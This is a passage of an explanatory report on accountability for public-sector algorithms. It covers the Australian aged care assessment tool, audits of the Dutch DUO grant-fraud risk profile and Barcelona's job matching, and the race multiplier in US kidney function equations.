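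The department also suggested that assessors' entries were to blame for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. That will be true in some cases. The Council of Elders (2026), which advises the government on aged care, noted in February that assessors had received inconsistent training and that their assessments differed as a result. But the department still needs a way to tell a bad entry from a bad rule. If an assessor enters everything correctly and still gets an implausible result, the rule may be at fault, yet the guidance gave assessors no option except telling the client to ask for a review.

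HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that some people in their 90s learned they could wait a year for care, and that a 91-year-old man in Melbourne died during a ten-month wait. These cases don't show that the algorithm ranked anyone wrongly, because the length of a wait depends on how many places the government funds as well as on the priority algorithm. Complaints that people were assigned less support than they already received are more direct evidence about the classification, though the earlier level may have been the mistaken one.

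By April the Commonwealth Ombudsman had announced an investigation. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. The Aged Care Guide, a consumer website, reports that twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight to return, and that Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt.

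Judging by the complaints, problems with the tool were detected quickly. The minister had to answer for it in Parliament 100 days after it came into use. But nobody had traced the disputed results to a particular threshold or coefficient, and no outsider could do so without the equations.

### Reviews, and why 59% is not the error rate

A person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. In 2026, the Aged Care Guide published a count of the outcomes of 541 requests.

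| Outcome | Requests | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers decided 224 cases on their merits and changed 132 of them (59%). This rate does not show that the tool gets most decisions wrong.

People ask for a review when they think a decision is wrong, so the 224 cases are likely to contain far more mistakes than a random sample would. The department has said assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If a similar number went through the tool in its first year, 132 changed decisions would be fewer than seven in every 10,000. This would understate the error rate, because many people with a bad result never ask for a review. They may be too ill, have no relative to help with the paperwork, or assume that a computer's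 answer is final.

The withdrawn requests make even the 541 hard to interpret. Some people may have withdrawn because the department had fixed the problem, and others because they had given up. The share of wrong decisions would be 24% if all the withdrawn requests and requests without standing concerned correct decisions, and 83% if they all concerned wrong ones. Both figures assume that the reviewers were always right.

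That assumption is doubtful, because reviewers presumably have to apply the same section 81-10 criteria as the original decision-maker. They can correct an answer that an assessor entered wrongly or consider new medical evidence, but they would have much more trouble correcting a result that follows from accurate answers and a badly chosen weight. Some of the 92 affirmed decisions could therefore be clinically wrong, and many of the 132 changed ones may have resulted from bad data rather than a bad algorithm. Tribunal members in Robodebt cases could reject averaging as unlawful, but the law requires the aged care calculation, so reviewers can mostly only check its inputs.

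The reversal rate is still a warning. When more than half of contested decisions change, a department ought to find out what changed in each one and whether the same answers keep causing problems. Sorting the 132 cases by cause would take little work.

### A correction function and a stalled bill

Under the original guidance, a mistake in an assessment could be corrected if the official who made the decision asked for the change within 42 days. In June 2026 the department announced a function that lets assessors reopen and amend a completed assessment. Sector experts called it a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Assessors can use it to fix wrong entries, but the algorithm will produce the same level again if the entries were already correct.

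The function also gives assessors an incentive to alter their answers. An assessor who believes that a client needs level 4 can't choose level 4, but can now go back and describe the client as slightly less capable. Many would refuse. Those who did it would be using the discretion that the department had abolished, without recording an override, and their altered answers would enter the data that the department uses to monitor and update the algorithm. The algorithm could then look increasingly accurate because assessors had learned which answers produce the level they want.

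Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill to restore the override. In his statement *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, David Batt, an MP from her side of politics, says the bill aims to ensure that any computerised tool supports rather than replaces the judgement of qualified assessors. He also repeats the charge that the government introduced the algorithm without a trial. The bill passed the Senate, but Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, reported that it had stalled by August 2026 after the governing Labor party moved to shut down debate.

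While the bill was still before the Senate, the government had offered a narrower change, which would give the final say on assessments to the System Governor, who is the head of the health department. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, welcomed this as a return of the "human element". But the government's version sends disputes to the department that runs the algorithm and manages the budget, whereas Ruston's bill would let a qualified assessor intervene.

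### The Ombudsman's findings and the department's defence

The Ombudsman published the investigation's report on 26 October 2026, almost a year after the launch. It found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors had no authority to replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results.

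The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations 17.1, on review and transparency, and 17.2, on independent auditing. The finding on transparency is hard to dispute, since the department's own official had discussed recommendation 17.1 in the email of 19 October 2025. The finding on auditing is a little harsh on a single department, because only the government as a whole could create or empower the monitoring body the Royal Commission had in mind.

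The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The official who had denied this a year earlier was partly right, because anyone with the equations can work out why the algorithm gave a particular result, which is not true of many machine-learning models. But the formula doesn't help claimants who can't see it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether it would let independent specialists recalculate a person's result. The information should be judged by whether it allows this, because a prose description of "compounding factors" would not have exposed Idaho's mistake.

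The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. The report therefore shows that the department ran an unaccountable system, but not whether the system was also inaccurate.

In its defence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. It has also said that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

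The trials also explain how politicians could say that nobody had tested the algorithm while the department cited 22,000 tests. Assessors tried out the questions, and the department used their answers to build the classification. To check the classification, independent clinicians would have had to judge the same cases as the algorithm and have their judgements compared with its results. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that David Pocock, an independent senator, told a parliamentary hearing that the department had never done this. An outside organisation had examined the data before the launch, but no provider, advocacy group or expert had audited the results.

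A large dataset doesn't fill that gap. If the trial assessors had recorded too little about dementia, ten times as many similar assessments would have made the department's estimates more precise but left the same error in them.

### Clinical judgement against uniform rules

Aged Care Insite published the broadest case against the algorithm. The article argues that each of the tool's 11 validated instruments has an error rate, and that these errors compound when the tool combines them. No study has measured how well the integrated assessments predict the services people go on to need, and the algorithm may fund people at systematically lower levels than experts would. The point about compounding is too strong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But a small remaining error still matters for someone close to the boundary between two funding levels. A systematic shortfall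 would be more serious because it wouldn't cancel out, and a comparison with clinicians' decisions could detect it.

The department's argument for consistency deserves serious consideration. The Council of Elders noted that inequity was prevalent under the previous arrangements. If assessors can override the algorithm, a client's funding may depend on which assessor does the assessment, or on how forcefully the family argues. Money is also limited. The government released 83,000 additional Support at Home places in 2025–26 and another 32,000 for the following year, and people still wait. If assessors mostly used an override to raise funding levels and the budget stayed the same, people further down the queue would wait longer.

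However, the algorithm delivers less consistency than the department implies. It guarantees only that identical answers produce identical funding. A client's funding can still depend on the assessor, because one may record that the client needs help to dress while another records that the same client manages slowly. Uneven training makes such differences more likely, and removing the override does not prevent them.

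Whether an override improves accuracy depends on how often assessors are right when they disagree with the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. If assessors use an override to correct 60 of the 100 wrong results but wrongly change 5% of the right ones, which is 45, the number of errors falls from 100 to 85. If they wrongly change 10% of the right results, errors rise to 130. The break-even point is just under 7%. These figures are invented, and the real ones could fall on either side of that point, because nobody has measured how accurate the algorithm is or how well assessors recognise its mistakes.

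The department could find out by having two clinicians independently classify a random sample of clients without seeing the algorithm's result. How often the clinicians agreed would show how consistent human judgement can be, and comparing their shared conclusions with the algorithm's would show where it goes wrong. A second group of assessors could then see the algorithm's result and decide whether to override it, to show whether they change the right cases. This would take staff time from a system under strain. The ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page from Australia's national audit office, reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. But a few hundred cases would be enough to start with.

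The department can limit the damage from bad overrides without banning them. The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing assessment delegates, the officials who make the formal decisions, to replace a result with their own decision if it is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The first ground is reasonably narrow, but the second could cover almost anyone, since more help is nearly always in a person's interests. A legislator worried about the budget would have reason to tighten the second ground.

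Even a narrow override could help turn corrections to individual cases into a correction to the rule, which reviews currently do badly. A clinician who had met the client would give a written reason for each override, and a cluster of similar reasons would show which part of the rule needs changing. Somebody would have to read the reasons for that purpose, though, and in 2025 the department planned to read them for breaches of the guidance.

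### The changes due in 2027

The department merely noted the Ombudsman's recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priority categories, and expects to table the report in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The independent review could supply the missing diagnosis if the reviewers get the equations and a sample of real cases to reassess. If they receive only descriptions of the method, they will be able to give an opinion on only part of the system, much as Taylor Fry did, and the department will decide what to do with the rest.

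As announced, neither measure includes a search for people whom the tool has already placed too low. This is a serious omission because people have only 28 days to ask for a review. Someone who received a decision in the tool's first week had until early December 2025 to ask, which was before most of the press coverage and four months before the Ombudsman began to investigate. Unless the January route accepts old decisions, that person's best option is to be reassessed by the same algorithm.

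## Audits from administrative records: Dutch student grants and a public employment service

The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined how Australia ran its aged care tool, but not which people the tool had placed too low. Answering such a question requires records of many decisions and a way to tell which groups the affected people belong to. Two European audits had at least some of this information. One examined the Dutch student finance agency, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), which used a points table for eleven years to choose which students to investigate for grant fraud. The other examined a job-matching service run by the city of Barcelona.

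### A points table for suspicion

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. The difference is about €2,000 a year, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, and some students who still live at home register at another address to get the larger grant. In 2011 a state secretary put the cost of this fraud at tens of millions of euros a year.

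By then DUO had already built a risk profile. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024), a study DUO commissioned from the foundation Algorithm Audit, describes how it was made. Staff chose the criteria using experience, common sense and patterns they found in lists of students, such as two families whose children had registered at each other's addresses. In 2010 DUO set the weights using data on 934 students, but it kept no record of its reasoning or of how it had picked those students. If staff had picked them because they looked suspicious, groups that already attracted suspicion would have received higher weights.

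From 2012 DUO calculated a score for everyone who received the grant:

risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on the type of education and is 1.2 for the lowest vocational levels, 1.1 for higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₂ comes from a table based on the student's age and the distance to their parents' address. It ranges from 5 to 120 points and is highest for young students living close to their parents. R₃ adds at most 30 points for some older students who have stayed at one address since they were young. A score of 60 or more meant "high risk".

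A 20-year-old university student who lived three kilometres from her parents got 75 points from the table. Her score was 75 × 0.8, or exactly 60, which made her high risk. When she turned 21, the table gave her 65 points, so her score fell to 52 and she became medium risk. A 21-year-old on a basic vocational course at the same distance scored 78. If DUO did not know the distance, the score was zero.

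An employee then went through the list for each region, usually from the highest score down, and decided whom to investigate. Staff had instructions to exempt student houses and single parents, among others, and to look for students who lived near their parents, although the score already included that distance. In 2014 students who shared a postcode with their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a home visit. An outside firm made the visits, and DUO used its reports to decide whether to reclaim the grant and impose a fine.

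### Why the profile seemed to work

In 2014, DUO found misuse in 38.9% of the cases it selected, compared with 3.6% in a random sample. This shows only that the whole selection process, including staff judgement, did better than random selection. The profile's distance criterion may account for nearly all of the difference, and its education and age criteria for none of it.

DUO also learned very little from the visits about the students it didn't select. It selected 2,810 of the 248,650 recipients in the 2014 data, or 1.1%. Students with low scores were seldom visited and so seldom caught cheating, which made the profile seem right about them in the files. This feedback loop affected how officials judged the profile, not its weights. DUO considered adapting the profile in 2015, when the government abolished the grant for new students in higher education, but did not change it.

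DUO did have better evidence from random samples that government auditors had helped it draw in 2014 and 2017 to estimate how much money it was still losing. Nobody seems to have used them to check the weights until the foundation Algorithm Audit did. It found that type of education predicted misuse in 2014 but not in 2017, that age did not predict it reliably in either year, and that only some of the distance bands did. It also found too little support for dividing students into six risk categories instead of two.

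These samples contained only 387 and 293 students. At the misuse rates DUO found, they would include about 14 and 11 cases of misuse, too few to show that education and age are irrelevant or to establish the education ministry's later conclusion that both criteria were unsuitable. Even so, DUO needed evidence for its weights and had none that anyone could check. It could feasibly have gathered that evidence. Distinguishing a misuse rate of 3% from one of 6% by the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% level) takes about 750 students in each group, or 1,500 checks in total, which is little more than half the number of students DUO selected from the 2014 recipients alone.

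### What the lawyers noticed

The three criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court judgments, yet Algorithm Audit found no sign that politicians, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned DUO of possible bias. The accountancy firm PwC, which investigated for the ministry, concluded that officials had not acted adequately on earlier signals, so someone had evidently raised concerns. Algorithm Audit relied on documents supplied by DUO and could not tell whether it had received them all.

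After a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked whether its profile discriminated directly and concluded that it did not. DUO does not appear to have considered indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral criterion mainly affects one group.

The Higher Education Press Agency had been questioning DUO since 2021. Together with the investigative newsroom Investico and the broadcaster NOS, it approached 70 lawyers, of whom 32 shared information. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023), these lawyers had defended students in 376 court cases and said that 367 of those students (98%) had a migration background. DUO was losing one court case in four.

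This was a poor measurement because most of the lawyers did not take part, those who did judged their clients' backgrounds themselves, and students who go to court are not a random sample of the accused. It was still more than enough reason to investigate. The minister stopped the selection method as soon as the reports appeared in June 2023, and DUO switched to random checks.

Earlier court defeats had also led to changes. When judges ruled that inspectors had handled a particular visit badly, DUO revised its guidelines for visits, but it did not reconsider how it chose whom to visit, which was where this fault lay. The detection lag was therefore about eleven years from 2012, or fourteen from the first pilots in 2009, though it was shorter if one counts the signals that officials neglected.

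### Measuring origin without recording it

DUO held no data on migration background, and Statistics Netherlands had not supplied its data when Algorithm Audit finished its first study in February 2024. PwC had instead used figures for whole postcode areas, a method Algorithm Audit had rejected because students are unlikely to resemble their neighbours. Based on PwC's findings, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, before anyone had measured it directly.

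On 6 May, the auditors received data from Statistics Netherlands, which had linked DUO's files to the countries where students and their parents were born. The data contained only counts for 1,401 groups, rounded to the nearest ten, so the auditors never learned any individual's origin, but they could see how the make-up of the population changed from one stage to the next. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives these results for 2014.

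| Stage | Share with a non-European background | Likelihood relative to students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 22.0% | – |
| Scored as high risk | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Selected for a check | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
| Had a visit that found no misuse | – | 3.0 times |

"Non-European background" here means that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. These students tended to get more points from the profile for education and distance. They made up 63.3% of students on the lowest vocational courses and 13.2% of those at university. Age lowered their scores, because they were older on average and the profile gave older students fewer points.

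Staff then widened the gap. Among students the profile had labelled high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Some of this difference may still be due to the profile, because "high risk" covered every score from 60 to 180 and staff started with the highest scores. The 2019 figures separate the staff's effect from the profile's more clearly, because non-European students were slightly less likely than Dutch-origin students to be labelled high risk that year (0.9 times as likely) but 3.6 times as likely to be selected. Many of those born abroad had no known parental address and so scored zero.

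Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual officials were prejudiced. The instructions could have had this effect on their own, for example by exempting student houses. But staff could also see each student's name, and the foundation did not study how they made their choices.

The last row of the table implies that checks on non-European students found misuse more often than checks on Dutch-origin students, because non-European students were 6.2 times as likely to be selected but only 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing. Algorithm Audit attributes most of the misuse found in this group to excessive checking, which explains why DUO found so many cases but not why it found more per check. Inspectors may have judged these students more harshly, staff may have had better grounds for selecting them, or misuse may have been more common among them. The random samples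 were too small to distinguish between these explanations.

Students of every origin had the same success rate when they objected to DUO's decision. The objection procedure still could not correct the bias, because 79–85% of those who objected in the years examined had a non-European background. In his letter to parliament, Dijkgraaf wrote that the bias appeared "even more pronounced than we thought", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

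### Refunds for everyone, including some who cheated

On 11 November 2024 Dijkgraaf's successor, Eppo Bruins, announced that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. According to his letter, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), the decision covers about 10,000 students, with just over €47 million in refunds and €14 million in administrative costs.

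The argument for refunds was legal. Two weeks earlier, a court in Overijssel had excluded the evidence from a home visit because DUO had chosen the student through a discriminatory process. DUO had no other evidence in that case or any of the others. A refund therefore does not depend on whether the student had lived at the address, and Bruins accepted that some people who had deliberately cheated would get their money back.

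Only about 80 cases were still before the courts, and 23 people had asked DUO to reopen a closed case. Everyone else had missed the deadline, lost or never objected, so their decisions would normally have stood. DUO is reopening these cases without waiting for a request, which Bruins expected to be cheaper as well as fairer. People with Robodebt claims, by contrast, had to register. The same month, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had given students higher scores without proper justification and had failed to evaluate the algorithm, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024).

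The first €200,000 in compensation went to several dozen students in February 2025 (Erasmus Magazine, *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO*, 2025). DUO began working through the closed cases that September and expects to finish in 2028.

Refunds gave nothing to students whom inspectors had visited and cleared, and did not compensate anyone for the distress of a false accusation. On 2 April 2026 a third minister, Rianne Letschert, accepted that the state was liable for damages. Under the scheme in Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), the state will offer €500 to about 12,000 people who were visited but not penalised. The 10,000 or so who were penalised can take €2,000 plus interest or ask for an individual assessment, which may result in a lower amount. Up to 4,000 people from the pilots of 2009 to 2012 have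 to come forward, because DUO lacks precise records of who they are.

Letschert's scheme will cost about €80 million, half of it for administration. The refunds bring the total to €141 million, of which roughly €54 million is for administration. DUO will handle the claims, although some students doubted that it could be objective. The ministry is paying for independent legal advice. The last individual claims should be settled in 2030.

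### Finding groups when nobody recorded them

Few auditors can get a statistics office to link files for them, and European data protection law restricts the collection of ethnic data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used the DUO files to try a method that doesn't need ethnic data.

The method looks for groups of similar people who get different results. Here, the result is whether a student was labelled high risk. The method starts with all students in one cluster. In each round, it takes the cluster in which results vary most and splits it in two, so that the students in each half resemble one another in education, age and distance. It keeps the split only if both halves are large enough and at least one has a high-risk rate no lower than the cluster that was split. It then repeats this with the remaining clusters.

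A search of this kind will find groups that differ even in random data. To guard against that, Holstege and colleagues formed the clusters using 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%, with a stricter threshold because they ran several tests. They excluded students whose distance was unknown, which left 214,599 people in the 2014 data, grouped into three clusters.

| Typical students in the cluster | Share of all students | High risk | Estimated non-European background |
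|---|---|---|---|
| University students, often living far from their parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students, often living near their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |

The clustering did not use the last column. Holstege and colleagues estimated it afterwards from counts supplied by Statistics Netherlands, to check whether the method had found the group identified in the earlier audit, and it broadly had. In the 2019 data, the method found two clusters, with high-risk rates of 17% and 46% and estimated non-European shares of 14% and 36%. A disparity that the overall ratio of 0.9 did not show thus reappears when unknown distances are left out.

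This is an easy test of the method. The clusters come from the same three characteristics that DUO used to calculate the score, so the method was bound to find that vocational students living near their parents scored higher, which anyone with the points table could already see. The method would be more useful for a system whose rule is secret or too complicated to read, because it could reduce thousands of combinations to a few groups that an auditor can describe.

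Even then, someone has to recognise who is in those groups. Without the last column, an auditor would know that half of one cluster was high risk but could only suspect a link with migration. Holstege and colleagues therefore present the tool as a starting point for human experts and say that it cannot establish discrimination. They also could not cluster students by wrong accusations, because DUO had investigated only 3,179 students.

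### Half a million pairings in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers through a commercial platform called TalentClue. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. The records usually gave the candidate's gender, but nobody outside the software company could see how the platform's search worked.

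The audit divides the process into seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst translates it into filters and keywords and runs a search. The platform returns some profiles, the analyst chooses a shortlist from them, and the employer interviews people and decides.

Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the agency does not systematically collect data on what happens after it sends a shortlist. The shortlists show clear gaps.

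| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Two of these ratios fall below the four-fifths benchmark that American regulators use. The vacancies matched with women's profiles also had minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average than those matched with men's, and lower in 15 of 20 sectors. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men.

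Some of the other findings are much less reliable. The data contain nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The service may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted at less than a third of the rate for men, but their rate is based on only 285 entries and about ten shortlistings. The figures for candidates from outside the EU are inconsistent. The paper lists 242 entries and gives the share that went forward to employers as 0.077%, which would be a fifth of one entry.

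The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Galdón-Clavell notes that this improvement is hard to interpret because the overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%. If women's relative disadvantage had stayed the same, that halving would have reduced the gap only to a little over 3 points. Women's relative chances therefore improved. With roughly equal numbers of men and women, the ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's rose from about 0.69 to 0.87. Nobody documented a change that would explain this, and an audit of either year alone would have given a misleading picture of the other.

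### Software or staff?

The Barcelona audit could not determine how much of the disparity came from TalentClue, because the company did not disclose how it matches and ranks candidates. The agency also did not record which keywords analysts chose, whether they used the platform's filters for sex and age, which profiles the search left out, or why analysts rejected candidates the platform returned.

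In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted, and their share also fell significantly in three other sectors. These drops came after the platform had produced its matches, which suggests that the analysts caused them. But the analysts may have started at the top of a list that TalentClue had ranked, or the men may have been better qualified, which can't be checked because the data contain no skills or work experience. Galdón-Clavell rules out candidates' own preferences because analysts do the matching, but a chart in the same paper refers to the salary of the role "applied to", so preferences may have played a part.

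In the DUO case, the auditors had the formula and the results of each stage, so they could see that the profile created a disparity in 2014 and that manual selection enlarged it. If they had examined only the algorithm, they would have reported a ratio of 2.0 for 2014 and little disparity for 2019, and missed most of what happened to students.

Auditors' findings therefore depend heavily on the access they are given. Algorithm Audit's first report could not address the accusation that had prompted it, because the data on origin were missing. DUO also supplied files that included records from the wrong years, so the foundation had to correct its analysis in February 2024. Both audits had the agency's cooperation, which is unusual. When Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked dozens of cities for access to their systems for detecting welfare fraud, only Rotterdam provided enough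 to trace how the model used personal data. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies require access to documentation and operational data in contracts to buy software. Barcelona Activa could also start recording its analysts' keywords and reasons without help from TalentClue.

### A disparity is not a missing reason

Neither disparity proves that a decision was arbitrary in the sense used here. If living near one's parents is a strong sign of grant fraud, a rule based on distance has a reason behind it, even though it burdens students with a non-European background more than others. The rule may still be unlawful, because European law allows it only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

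A criterion can also be arbitrary without producing the disparity auditors are looking for. DUO had no reliable evidence for giving younger students more points, but doing so lowered the relative scores of non-European students. In an audit of migration background alone, the age criterion would have made the profile look better. The evidence that the criterion was arbitrary came from the undocumented study of 934 students and from the random samples.

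The equivalent evidence does not exist for Barcelona. An analyst may have had a sound reason for every rejection, but nobody recorded the reasons. The audit appeared almost four years after the last decision in its data, and the paper mentions no candidate whose case the agency reopened.

DUO is in a better position to find out whether any of its old criteria should be reinstated. Since June 2023 it has been choosing students to check at random, exempting a few vulnerable groups. If it makes enough of these checks, it will have the unbiased data on misuse that it lacked when it set the weights in 2010. The ministry wants a new risk-based method, and has promised to test the proposed criteria for links with migration background and to have an independent expert check the algorithm.

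## The United States kidney waiting list: giving back lost waiting time

For more than twenty years, the standard formulas for kidney function gave Black patients a higher score than other people with the same blood test result, so some of them joined the waiting list for a kidney later than they otherwise would have. From January 2023, every US kidney transplant programme had to look for these patients on its waiting list and move their starting dates earlier to give back the lost time.

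### When the clock starts

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) measures how fast the kidneys clean the blood, in millilitres per minute. In a healthy young adult it is above 90. Measuring it directly requires giving the patient a tracer and taking timed samples of blood and urine, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. The estimate, called eGFR, comes from a regression equation that also uses age and sex.

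The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for allocating organs. *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR) Calculations* (Poff, 2022), a paper for the network's board, explains that a hospital can register an adult at any time, but waiting time begins only when the patient's eGFR is 20 or lower or the patient starts regular dialysis. Waiting time counts heavily in deciding who gets the next suitable kidney.

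The equations multiplied Black patients' results by a fixed factor. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) gives the factors for the main versions. The last column shows the result each version would give a Black patient whose result would otherwise be 18.

| Equation | Factor for Black patients | 18 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| MDRD, original version (1999) | 1.180 | 21.2 |
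| MDRD, shorter version (recalibrated 2006) | 1.212 | 21.8 |
| CKD-EPI, creatinine (2009) | 1.159 | 20.9 |
| CKD-EPI, creatinine and cystatin C (2012) | 1.08 | 19.4 |

The 2009 equation multiplies this Black patient's result of 18 by 1.159, which gives 20.9. That is above the limit of 20, so waiting time does not start. It would start that day for a white patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine. The multiplier delayed the start for any Black patient whose unadjusted result was between about 17.3 and 20. A patient whose kidney function falls by two points a year takes about 16 months to go from 20 to 17.3.

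*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) estimated the delay from the records of 1,616 Black adults with kidney disease. With the multiplier, the estimated filtration rate fell below 20 for 462 of them during the study. Without it, 589 would have fallen below 20, and the median time from enrolment to that point would have been 12.0 years instead of 13.9.

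### The case for the multiplier and the case against it

The multiplier was chosen deliberately to fit a pattern in patient data, unlike Idaho's backward coefficients, which were an accident. The 1999 equation came from a study that measured kidney function directly in 1,628 patients. Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than white participants of the same age and sex whose kidneys worked equally well, so an equation without an adjustment would have underestimated their kidney function. The larger dataset used for the 2009 equation showed a similar difference, with measured kidney function on average 15.9% higher in Black participants at equal creatinine, age and sex.

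Mohottige and colleagues object to turning that average into a rule for every Black patient. Only about 12% of the participants in the 1999 study were Black, and study staff had assigned race, probably by skin colour. The researchers justified the adjustment by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average, but the studies they cited had serious flaws. Nobody had established why creatinine was higher, and diet may have contributed. The 2009 team kept race as a variable and reused the earlier study's data. The difference is hard to explain as fixed and biological, because the equations did badly in Ghana and South Africa and the multiplier substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African descent in Europe.

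Every coefficient in a regression is an average, including the ones for age and sex, so the case against the multiplier depends on how accurate the estimates were for patients near the threshold. Zelnick and colleagues had direct measurements of kidney function for 311 Black participants. Where measured function was between 20 and 25, the 2009 equation's estimate was 5.1 points too high on average with the multiplier and 1.3 too high without it. Where measured function was between 40 and 45, the estimate was almost exactly right with the multiplier and 5.9 points too low without it. The multiplier was fitted to people with all degrees of kidney function, and it was least accurate around the point where the transplant network relied on it.

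The sample near the threshold was small (44 people), and sorting patients by an imperfect measurement exaggerates this kind of pattern. Zelnick and colleagues also report that estimates without the multiplier correlated better with measured function. That can't be right if they compared the same people, because multiplying every estimate by 1.159 doesn't change the correlation. The evidence on average error doesn't depend on that claim.

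Some doctors wanted to keep the multiplier because eGFR affects much more than transplants. If the estimate is too low, a patient may get too little chemotherapy, be refused the diabetes drug metformin or fail to qualify for a clinical trial. The same error would let a transplant candidate start accruing waiting time early, so no single adjustment could be the cautious choice for all of these decisions.

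The replacement equation, published in 2021, left out race and refitted the other coefficients. As a result, its estimates tend to be slightly low for Black people and slightly high for everyone else, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes. Deleting the multiplier from the old equation without refitting it would have underestimated Black adults' kidney function by more, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a study of English patients, found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black participants than for white ones. But it also found that removing the multiplier from the older equation did not significantly reduce its accuracy for Black participants.

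The worry about accuracy was therefore reasonable, and a better blood test may do more to address it than adjusting the equation again. Cystatin C is a second marker of kidney function that seems to vary less with race. The English study found no evidence that equations using it were less accurate for any ethnic group. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled American studies and found that equations combining cystatin C with creatinine gave estimates that were on average 1.8 points too low for both Black and non-Black participants, although the figure for Black participants was much less certain. The cystatin C test costs more than a creatinine test, and many laboratories don't offer it.

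### From a ban to a search of every list

Laboratories reported the multiplier's effect openly, typically printing one result for Black patients and another for everybody else, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). Even so, American medical organisations did not begin to reconsider the 1999 equation until 2019. Doctors who saw both numbers every day had been taught that the higher one was correct for a Black patient.

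In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force. It compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function and recommended the race-free equation in 2021. The transplant network banned race-based equations for its own purposes from 27 July 2022, and hospitals could use any equation without a race variable.

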